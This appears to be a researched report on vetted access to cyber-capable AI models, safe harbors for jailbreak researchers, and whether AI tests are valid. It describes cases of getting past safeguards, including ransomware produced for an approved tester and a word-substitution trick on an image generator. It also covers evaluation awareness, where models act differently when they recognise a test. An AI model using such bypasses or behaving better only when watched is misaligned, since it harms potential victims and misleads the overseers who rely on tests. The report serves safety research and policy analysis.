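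Anthropic is therefore phasing out such keys. The two higher tiers already require an organization to turn them off in its approved workspaces, and Defense Access will stop accepting them on December 15. Instead, a company's software will prove its identity through the company's own sign-in system and receive a temporary token. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* states that requests fail once that token expires.

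Kirk recommends IP allowlists, like the one OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, to limit what a thief can do with a stolen key from outside the customer's network. They don't stop an intruder inside that network, so they work best combined with rules for devices.

**Renting and lending.** A tester might also sell access to her account or let a friend use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid this, but a sign-in check can't enforce the rule by itself, because the tester could sign in with her own key and pass along other people's requests. Poison Claude, an unauthorized reseller that Kirk describes, had nearly 900 active users. It relied on promotional credits from Amazon's cloud service, not on verified accounts, but if a similar business used a verified account, all its customers' requests would appear to come from one tester.

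The provider can notice this only by examining what the account does over time, which is one reason Anthropic requires data retention. OpenAI handles retention separately from approval for Daybreak, which neither includes zero data retention nor rules it out. Projects that combine zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber generally have to use Private Safety Processing.

### Misuse from inside

Sign-in security doesn't prevent misuse by someone who is entitled to sign in. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that it would give the model to a limited number of companies. They used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that they got in partly because one of them was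 a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its vendors' systems.

Both articles rely on Bloomberg's reporting, and neither describes any damage. The case is still instructive because Anthropic considered this model too dangerous for general release and had chosen which companies could use it. The people in the forum apparently didn't have to get past that selection, since one of them already worked for a company with access.

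Anthropic's current conditions would make such a leak less likely. An organization with Red Team or Specialized Access can add only people from the team named in its application, and it must attest that it runs background checks. The user limit also gives it a reason to keep the group small, because every administrator counts toward the limit. A company with 70 testers and six administrators who don't test would have 76 people in a tier that allows 75, and every workspace would lose its special access until the company removed somebody.

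Defense Access has no default limit on users. On a Team plan it applies to everyone in the organization, including people who don't work on security. A company that wants to restrict it to a few people needs an Enterprise plan or the Claude Console.

A legitimate user may also ask for something that the approval excludes, and then the provider has to rely on its blocks. Those blocks failed in April, when Claude Code wrote ransomware for Helton, a tester Anthropic had approved for other work. He called the exclusion "more of a suggestion" than a hard control and thought the verification process "wasn't exactly robust".

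If Anthropic tells approved users that ransomware stays blocked, one report of an approved user getting it is enough to show that the block isn't reliable. But we can't tell from one report how often the block fails, because Helton might have been unlucky or might have phrased the request unusually. He doesn't describe making the same request from an unapproved account, so we also can't tell whether the approval made the difference. Nor does he report whether the program would have worked on a real victim's computer, and his experience predates the current tiers.

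Settling the question would require sending the same prohibited requests many times from approved and unapproved accounts and comparing the results. Anthropic could do this easily, but an outsider would need its permission because the requests would be meant to test the safeguards.

Helton compares the program to the know-your-customer rules for banks, which require a bank to confirm who a customer is, learn what that customer's normal activity looks like, and watch risky customers more closely. He wonders whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to protect itself if a victim of an AI-assisted attack sues. It could easily be both. The comparison also suggests that an AI provider that verifies testers carefully still has to pay attention to what they do afterward, since a bank that checks passports carefully but ignores strange transfers will catch few money launderers.

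### Google and the cloud platforms

Google introduced its own version, the Fairwind Program, on September 2, 2026. It gives governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology companies early access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Flynn (2026), a vice president for security at Google, writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program had more than 650 partners at launch.

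Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets conditions similar to those for Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher tiers. As of November 2026, it requires phishing-resistant sign-in for each user and prohibits partners from sharing or selling access. Google investigates an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Only internal security, incident response and penetration testing teams may use the model, and the organization must track how its employees use it. Permitted work includes authorized attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis.

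Google describes the program only for organizations, which apply through their Google Cloud contact, so an independent bug hunter would have a better chance with Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Google Cloud customers outside the program can still use CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, with publicly available models.

Buying a model through another company's cloud doesn't avoid the vetting either. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Daybreak models, but customers still need OpenAI's approval. Anthropic restricts its verification program on Bedrock to organizations with an exemption from data retention, because the program normally requires people to review automated safety flags and Bedrock doesn't yet allow that. Anthropic expects to open the program to more Bedrock customers once its system for customer-controlled storage is ready.

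### Permission to attack the model

"Red Team Access" and "Daybreak Red" let testers use the model to attack other systems, but the names can be misleading because neither program permits testers to red-team the model itself. Anthropic's program adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards and the rule against jailbreaking Claude without authorization still apply in every tier. Even a tester whom Anthropic trusts to attack a power grid would break that rule if she tried to jailbreak the biology safeguards on her own initiative.

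She can get permission for that through a bounty program. Anthropic's model safety bounty and OpenAI's biology bounty both reward universal jailbreaks, which work across a set of dangerous biological questions instead of just one. In May 2026, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for each new one, depending on how detailed and accurate the harmful answers were. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 on July 9, when it turned a bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private program. It may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

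The vetting for bounty programs looks lighter than for the security programs. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires them to have a ChatGPT account already. Anthropic reviews applications and invites the people it accepts through HackerOne. Neither company's description mentions a passport or a hardware key. The lighter vetting makes some sense, because a bounty tester is trying to get past safeguards that remain switched on, while a verified security tester has asked the provider to relax them.

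Google's bounty program for its AI products, by contrast, excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) and alignment problems when it launched in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Google said that a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", but encouraged people to report them anyway.

Anthropic and OpenAI pay testers but require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what its agreement covers. Under Anthropic's, participants may reveal that the program exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not publish a jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They must also keep information about the test questions, classifiers, models and other participants confidential.

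Anthropic has far more freedom with a tester's work than she does. It may store, share and publish whatever she submits, indefinitely and without owing her anything further. Some of the secrecy required of her is easy to defend, since a working method for extracting dangerous biological information shouldn't circulate. It is harder to justify always applying the same secrecy to a jailbreak that has been fixed. The terms may be acceptable to a tester who wants the money. An academic who has to publish her results should ask Anthropic for written consent before she starts, because once she has signed, Anthropic can decide whether her findings are published.

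## Does identifying yourself protect you from a ban or a lawsuit?

A tester who doesn't want to sign such an agreement can still jailbreak a model from an account in her own name and publish the results. But using her name doesn't give her permission, and the provider will know which account to close and whom to sue.

Two kinds of promise from a company could protect a tester. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows stated rules. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts of good-faith researchers. A company can make the first promise without the second, so a tester who is safe from a lawsuit may still lose her account.

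### What Anthropic promises bounty hunters

Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 7, 2026 includes a legal safe harbor. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over a person's research if she makes a good-faith effort to find and report vulnerabilities under the policy. Among other things, she must:

- exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists
- keep none of the data she comes across
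- report the flaw without making threats or demanding payment
- tell nobody else about it until Anthropic has confirmed it in writing
- comply with all applicable laws

The last condition could undermine the promise. A tester needs a safe harbor most when somebody claims her research was illegal. If Anthropic made that claim, it could argue she had broken the condition and lost her protection. Anthropic also decides at its "sole discretion" whether she acted in good faith, so it would be judging its own dispute with her. The promise still has some value, because a company that invited people to test its systems and then sued them would have trouble finding more volunteers.

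If Anthropic updates the policy, the old version still applies to vulnerabilities that researchers have already reported. A tester gets this protection only once she reports a flaw. If she tests for a month and reports a flaw at the end, but Anthropic changes the policy in the third week, her report comes under the new version.

The policy contains no promise about accounts. Anthropic could therefore ban a tester without breaking its word.

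It also puts jailbreaks outside the program's scope. Anthropic asks people who encounter one to email the details to a separate address, and it has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats. But these invitations to report jailbreaks don't clearly give testers permission to look for them, and Anthropic's usage policy still prohibits jailbreaking without prior authorization. A tester who follows every rule of the bounty program may therefore have legal protection for finding a way into another customer's files but not for getting Claude to produce prohibited content.

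Anthropic has been more open about cybersecurity jailbreaks. It launched a program on HackerOne for reporting those that work on Fable 5, along with a proposed scale for rating their severity. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the program's terms. The program pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies whose models have the same weakness.

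Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They suspect Anthropic treats cybersecurity differently from biology because of pressure from the US government, which had restricted access to Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak. They may be right, but Anthropic could also reasonably think a published biology jailbreak would do more damage than a cybersecurity one.

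### OpenAI's two positions

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. It covers problems such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent and make it leak its user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there is a specific way to fix them.

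The program also covers ways to evade OpenAI's own suspensions and bans. A tester could therefore earn a reward for showing that a ban doesn't work, but in the announcement OpenAI doesn't promise not to ban her for trying, and it doesn't mention legal protection.

In early 2024, after reading a draft of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but thought it was unclear which activities the wording protected.

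The uncertainty remained in August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that safe harbors may not clearly apply because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programs. A tester who wants to rely on OpenAI's 2024 wording should first check that it is still in force and ask OpenAI in writing whether it covers her method. A place in the private biology bounty would settle whether she has permission, but OpenAI's rule for that program, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, puts "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the non-disclosure agreement.

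### The suspensions behind the 2024 proposal

OpenAI changed its safe harbor because of a campaign that began with suspended accounts. Longpre and 22 colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the suspended researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the suspensions were mistakes.

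They did describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, also one of the 23, who found that the image generator Midjourney had what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

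Midjourney then added a threat to its terms of service. If a user knowingly infringed somebody's copyright and this cost Midjourney money, the company would "come find You and collect that money from You". Someone testing whether an image generator copies protected work has to try to make it do so, and might reasonably worry that the threat applied to her.

The researchers also compared the rules of seven companies. The table shows their findings on protection and enforcement in early 2024.

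| Company | Safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for enforcement | Offers appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |

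No company earned full marks for its safe harbor, though some offered partial protection. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if the tester reported any harmful output immediately, but made no explicit legal promise.

Some of the table is out of date. For example, Anthropic now has an appeals process and publishes how often appeals succeed. But its wording on good faith is almost the same as what Longpre and colleagues criticized in 2024.

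The paper also describes how fear changed people's research. Some testers chose milder attacks, or tested text instead of more disturbing images. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, and they note that it excludes anyone too worried to do such research at all. It shows that people in the field had this fear, but not how much research it prevented.

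### The case for two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer both a legal and a technical safe harbor covering every kind of flaw, including any output the usage policy prohibits.

The legal part responds to two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Companies have used such laws against security researchers, but it is less clear how they apply to someone who only types an unusual prompt into a chatbot.

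When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, so it might call a tester's prompts an attack too. But the penalties that Longpre and colleagues report for AI testers are suspensions, not lawsuits. In 2024, a tester was more likely to lose her account than to be sued, although a lawsuit would have hurt her far more.

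The researchers proposing a safe harbor say that protection would depend on a person's conduct, which the person would have to justify afterward. This is their answer to the objection that criminals will claim to be researchers. Someone who stole data or sold a jailbreak would not be protected, whatever they had called themselves.

This works well for lawsuits, because a court can spend months examining what happened. It works less well for suspensions, because a provider that sees a stream of requests for a working bioweapon has to decide immediately whether to cut off the account. If it waits for proof of bad faith, the sender may already have the answers.

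The researchers proposed two solutions to this problem. The company could approve testers in advance, preferably with a university or nonprofit doing the vetting. Or it could keep suspending accounts but give testers a fair appeal, with published criteria, a deadline for the company's answer and a reason for the decision. An appeal is less work for the company, but the tester has no account while she waits.

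In a blog post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, eight members of the group added that a technical safe harbor should also protect testers from measures such as rate limits. Limiting a tester to ten requests a day prevents most kinds of red teaming as effectively as closing her account.

*How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem* describes how a security professional who goes by chasepd lost access to Claude after about a year as a paying customer. Anthropic also blocked chasepd's phone number, and it refunded the subscription but not the money in the API account. Almost two months after appealing, chasepd had received only an automated message about violations of the terms of service. Anthropic had a phone number and a year of payments, but neither the customer's identity nor that history led to a conversation. This is one side of the story, and chasepd doesn't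 know which activity led to the ban.

### What companies have changed since

In 2025, Longpre and a larger group published a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which shifted the focus from protecting researchers to handling the flaws they find. It recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs that offer legal safe harbor and cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending a report to every company whose AI has the same flaw. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool for sharing reports this way. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. CERT/CC can't force an AI company to respond, though.

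A survey of company policies suggests that safe harbors were still uncommon in 2025. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 (36%). Of the 168 companies with a policy, 48 mentioned AI flaws.

Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. That is about 32 and 22 companies respectively, or together roughly one in five of all 264. Even these clauses may not help somebody who jailbreaks a model. Piao and colleagues found that policies accepted reports of jailbreaks only 27% of the time, compared with 90% for model extraction (copying a model by sending it many queries).

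HackerOne tried to fill this gap. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research, which companies can adopt alongside its older one for ordinary security research. A company that adopts it agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorized
- refrain from legal action
- exempt researchers from some restrictions in its terms of service
- support them if a third party makes a claim over authorized research

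The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a tester jailbreaks a shop's chatbot and the model behind it belongs to OpenAI, the shop can't give her permission on OpenAI's behalf.

In its guidance on safe harbors, HackerOne also rejects the kind of discretion that Anthropic reserves. It recommends that a company not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that the two sides look to accepted practice if they disagree. It also advises companies not to withdraw the protection after the research is done.

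HackerOne's terms don't mention account suspension. The exemption from the terms of service might help, since a breach of the terms is a common reason for a ban. But an automated system can suspend an account before anyone checks whether the exemption applies, and a company could restrict an account for another reason.

It is also hard to tell how many companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. The older safe harbor is on by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement names well-known customers, including Anthropic, but doesn't identify any company that has adopted the AI version. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy of May 7, 2026, the fields for both safe harbors are empty, although Anthropic's previous disclosure program, which closed to new reports that day, had the older one. Empty fields are weak evidence, but together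 with the exclusion of jailbreaks, they suggest that Anthropic had not adopted the AI version for this program. Participating programs display a badge, so testers can check for themselves.

### The law on good-faith testing

Governments can protect testers even when companies don't. The best-known protection in the United States is a 2022 Justice Department policy under which prosecutors should not charge people with computer crimes for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must aim only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way that avoids harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

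The Justice Department's policy concerns criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing her account. It also may not cover much of AI research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men isn't obviously looking for a security flaw.

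Longpre and colleagues explain that a company offering a safe harbor can promise not to sue testers, but can't promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges. This matters most for image and video generators, because some of what they can produce is illegal in certain countries even when requested for a test.

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 of US copyright law every three years. Security researchers have won one, and in the round that ended in 2024, supporters asked for another to cover testing AI systems for problems such as bias and harmful content. The office recommended against it that October. It found that the difficulties researchers described came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201, which implies that an exemption would not have restored anyone's account.

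Tim Boucher, a trust and safety researcher, wrote a statement to the office supporting an exemption. He had found that a major image generator would produce non-consensual nude images if he replaced forbidden words with innocent ones such as "beach party" and then asked for variations. The company had no disclosure program or private way to report such problems, so he published his findings. Two weeks later, a journalist reproduced the problem and wrote about it. The company suspended Boucher's account without an explanation or a chance to appeal. A second journalist then found that the flaw was still there.

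Boucher wanted to check whether the company had fixed it, but he would have needed a new account. He had learned that getting around a suspension might expose him to liability under the DMCA, so he stopped. He wrote that he would not have published if he had known about this law.

A court might not treat opening a second account as circumvention, but Boucher would have had to risk a lawsuit to find out. The company could easily have recognized and closed an account in his own name, and using a false name would have made him look as though he had something to hide.

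The next round of exemptions is under way, and as of early September 2026, four petitions had asked the office to renew the exemption for good-faith security research. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project Disclose.io, predicted that the renewal would go through unopposed. Renewal would preserve the existing protection for people who look for flaws in software, but it would not by itself add protection for work like Boucher's.

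The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to a technical safe harbor. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, and not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing or publishing. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure procedure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

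The code's commitment against technical retaliation matters because suspending an account is the easiest way for a provider to punish an evaluator. But the commitment appears in the rules on evaluators who are given access by the company, so it may not cover someone like Boucher, who tests the public product without asking. The code is also voluntary.

Legal reform has moved slowly in Britain. The June 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse* reported that a proposed defense under the Computer Misuse Act would cover only 300 of the country's 69,600 security researchers. A separate amendment would require the government to report within 12 months on whether good-faith researchers need such a defense. The House of Lords had not yet reached that amendment after two committee sittings in early September, according to *Policy Pulse*.

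**US states.** Disclose.io also examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law by August, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills create no liability for researchers, but they also include no safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an AI model.

The bills regulate large developers instead. Two of them, one in Michigan and one that has stalled in Illinois, would require developers to plan for any large-scale cyberattack that a model assists. The four laws count a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, which leaves out attacks that a person directs. Disclose.io argues that a duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives providers another reason to block an ambiguous request, even if the sender has permission. It presents this as an inference,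 and providers were already blocking such requests before the bills existed. The Connecticut law is better for authorized testers than the others because it defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization". An authorized test isn't a cyberattack under that law, but the law doesn't stop a provider from suspending the tester.

### When a name helps

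Identifying yourself as evidence of good faith helps only if good faith affects the decision. Good faith matters under the Justice Department's policy and under a safe harbor that covers the test. It may also persuade an employee who reviews a suspended account. But a well-meaning tester can still breach the usage policy, and a company that only wants to stop embarrassing publications may not care about the tester's motives.

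Suppose two people find and publish the same jailbreak, one using an account in her own name and the other using a pseudonym and a new email address. A grateful provider can thank the first tester, ask her how the jailbreak works and invite her to its next private program, but it may never manage to contact the second. A hostile provider's lawyers can write to the first tester the same day. To sue the second, they would first have to identify him, perhaps by getting a court order against his email provider. Many companies would give up at that point unless the damage was serious.

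A provider may also do nothing. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI under his own name about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He didn't get into trouble, but he and Gleave say he received only an automated reply.

A provider can't remove all the legal risk, because a tester's work may also affect other companies. If she gets a chatbot to reveal files that belong to one of the provider's business partners, the partner could sue her even though the provider has promised not to. Under the safe harbor of GitHub, the code-hosting company, GitHub shares a researcher's name with a third party only if she agrees in writing. It also gets the third party to promise not to take legal action against her before it passes on the technical details of her report. Anthropic's promise to keep a researcher's name private has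 an exception for legal process, so a partner with a court order could still obtain the name.

A tester gets much more protection from written permission than from identifying herself. A useful permission would list the account, the models, the methods and the dates. It would also include the provider's promise not to suspend the account for that work, and the name of an employee who can restore it if an automated system suspends it anyway. But to get this permission, she has to tell the provider in advance what she will test and when.

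## Is a test still valid if the provider knows who is testing?

A provider that knows what a tester will do, and when, has time to prepare. In the best-known precedent, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of installing, in about 482,000 diesel cars, software that detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and other signals. The software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

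Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test procedure, not who was running it, so an anonymous inspector in the same laboratory would have got the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

Someone who tests an AI system may see something different from what other people see for three reasons:

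- The provider treats her specially on purpose.
- Her account has different safeguards from an ordinary one.
- The model infers from the conversation that somebody is testing it.

Giving the provider her name can cause the first two problems. It has much less to do with the third.

### Special access

Providers openly give some testers a different system. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prototypes of its safeguards and "helpful-only" models, which have certain guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so that AISI could test parts of the system separately. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators of GPT-5 had access ranging from a model with the normal filters to one with none.

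Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers its classifiers' scores. A tester who can see the scores knows which version of a prompt came closest to getting past the classifiers, while an attacker sees only whether it worked. The flaws she finds are real, but how long she takes to find them is a poor guide to how long an attacker would take.

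AISI's December 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows why special access can be right for one question and wrong for another. AISI gave the model a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The model started without a login and had to take over the Windows systems in the research department. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

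AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, which is the right choice for measuring capability. If a model refuses to attack the network, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have succeeded, and a government needs to know what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a jailbreak. The test still doesn't show the most that Astra can do, because better tools or human guidance might improve its results. The attack was easier than it would be in reality, though, because no security staff responded to it and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

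The result doesn't show what a member of the public can get from Astra, as AISI points out. That also depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack that lasts 42 hours takes many steps, and the safeguards have a chance to stop it at each one, so the two findings together don't imply that 8.5% of attempted break-ins would succeed.

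OpenAI's benchmark results can mislead in the same way. The company tested Astra on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and notes that the results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. By November, however, Blue users had the standard safeguards on Astra. A Blue customer who tried to reproduce the results then might have got refusals.

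### Tests that a company can game

The examples so far are harmless if the tester reports her conditions, because readers can take them into account. It would be much worse if an AI provider secretly showed a known safety tester a better-behaved system. So far, the only precedents for this come from other fields.

The closest AI case is from April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta released a different version. The entry's name included the word "experimental", but LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters.

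Such a switch can be hard to detect. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that must give regulators a special interface for auditing its software. If the real system breaks the rules, the company can connect a compliant one to that interface. The auditor sees only the answers, and can't tell from a consistent set of acceptable answers which system produced them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because they all go to the substitute.

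They simulated this with a program that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The program gave women a favorable result only 0.24 times as often as men, well below the required 0.8. On the audit interface, the simulated company changed some of the women's unfavorable results to favorable ones. Once it changed about 32% of them, an auditor who used only that interface concluded that the company was complying.

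The auditor then used 127 of 750 queries to compare the audit interface with the one ordinary users see. The ordinary interface didn't record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Despite the wrong guesses, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

The method has two conditions that also matter for AI testing. The company must not recognize the auditor on the ordinary interface, and it must not supply the estimate of how much the two interfaces normally differ. A company that supplies the estimate can set it high enough to hide the manipulation. A tester who finds a gap between two Claude accounts therefore shouldn't rely on Anthropic's claim alone that the gap is normal randomness. She can measure the randomness herself by comparing two ordinary accounts.

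This was a simulation, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also cite real discrepancies between TikTok's research API and its public app, and similar ones at Meta. These may come from bugs, so they don't prove that either company meant to deceive.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) explains that some audit methods assume a platform won't change an answer it has already given. That is a bad assumption for chatbots, which may refuse a prompt once and answer it a minute later. A single changed answer is therefore no evidence of manipulation, and the tester has to compare rates of behavior, such as refusal, over many prompts.

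If a company knows the questions in a test, it can also game the test without knowing who is running it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study platforms that regulators judge by a published safety score. Suppose a classifier gives each post a harm score between 0 and 1, and the platform passes if the average score of the posts it recommends is at most 0.20. The platform can reword a hateful post to lower its score without changing its meaning.

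If every harmful post scores at least α, the share of harmful posts can't be higher than the average score divided by α. In one example, the average score is 0.20 and the lowest-scoring version of a harmful post gets 0.10. The upper limit is then 0.20 / 0.10, or 200%, which rules nothing out. The proposed remedy is to give every version of a post the highest score that any version with the same meaning gets. The lowest score for a harmful post then rises to 0.85, and the limit falls to 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24%.

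They tested this only on invented data, and it depends on people agreeing about which posts mean the same thing. But a jailbreak tester can still use the idea. A provider that has seen her prompts could train its model to refuse those exact wordings, so she should try several wordings of each request and count the request as refused only if the model refuses all of them. This matters more when she is identifiable, because the provider would have to pick an anonymous tester's prompts out from everybody else's.

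### Checking which model answered

A provider can also change a test result by answering with a different model. OpenAI did this with suspicious Codex requests in May 2026, and other reasons to do it might be to save money or cope with heavy demand. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize benchmark questions and answer them with the genuine model, or mix answers from the genuine and substitute models to make the switch harder to notice.

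The best detection methods use prompts that don't look like a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one for open-weight models. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the API and several from her own copy of the model, and notes where the API's answer ranks among them. If the API is running the same model, its answers should land at every rank about equally often. If they cluster at one end, the API is running something different from her copy.

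A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), is designed to detect a provider that uses a cheaper model for only some requests. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. When the substitute answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services.

These methods need the advertised model as a reference. Only OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra, so an outside tester can't use these methods to check whether the model she gets is really Astra. At best, she can check whether two accounts seem to get the same model.

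### Accounts with different safeguards

Providers document this problem themselves, so the evidence is strong. OpenAI's August test showed how much completion rates can differ between standard access and Daybreak Red's specialized models, so a tester using Red would be badly wrong to report her refusal rate as a fact about "ChatGPT".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a stricter setting that Astra uses for flagged accounts, which biases results the other way. Someone who has spent months on jailbreaks may have a flagged account and so find Astra safer than a new user would. Testing anonymously doesn't solve this, because OpenAI can flag an anonymous account once it has sent enough suspicious requests.

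An approved Daybreak user can easily check part of the difference by sending each prompt twice from the same project, once with her special access and once with the setting "standard". Everything else about the account stays the same, so a difference beyond normal randomness shows what the program changes. But if OpenAI has flagged her account, the "standard" answers may still differ from those a stranger would get.

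Anthropic's bounty testers have a harder time checking whether the system they test is the one the public uses. If their model alias matches the live system, as Anthropic says, a jailbreak that works on the alias should also work on an ordinary account. But a tester would need permission to try it there, and Anthropic's consent to publish any difference she found.

### When the model recognizes the test

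The tester may get an unrepresentative result even if the provider does nothing unusual, because the model itself may be able to tell a test from real use. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test makes it look safer than it is.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which was which. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 with an earlier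 set of transcripts.

A model that can recognize a test when someone asks may not think about it otherwise. Researchers often look for unprompted remarks in a model's written reasoning, but these are becoming less useful. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's results for two versions of Claude:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
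|---|---|---|
| Recognized a test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being in a test without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Somebody who looked only at the second row would think that the newer model was less aware of tests.

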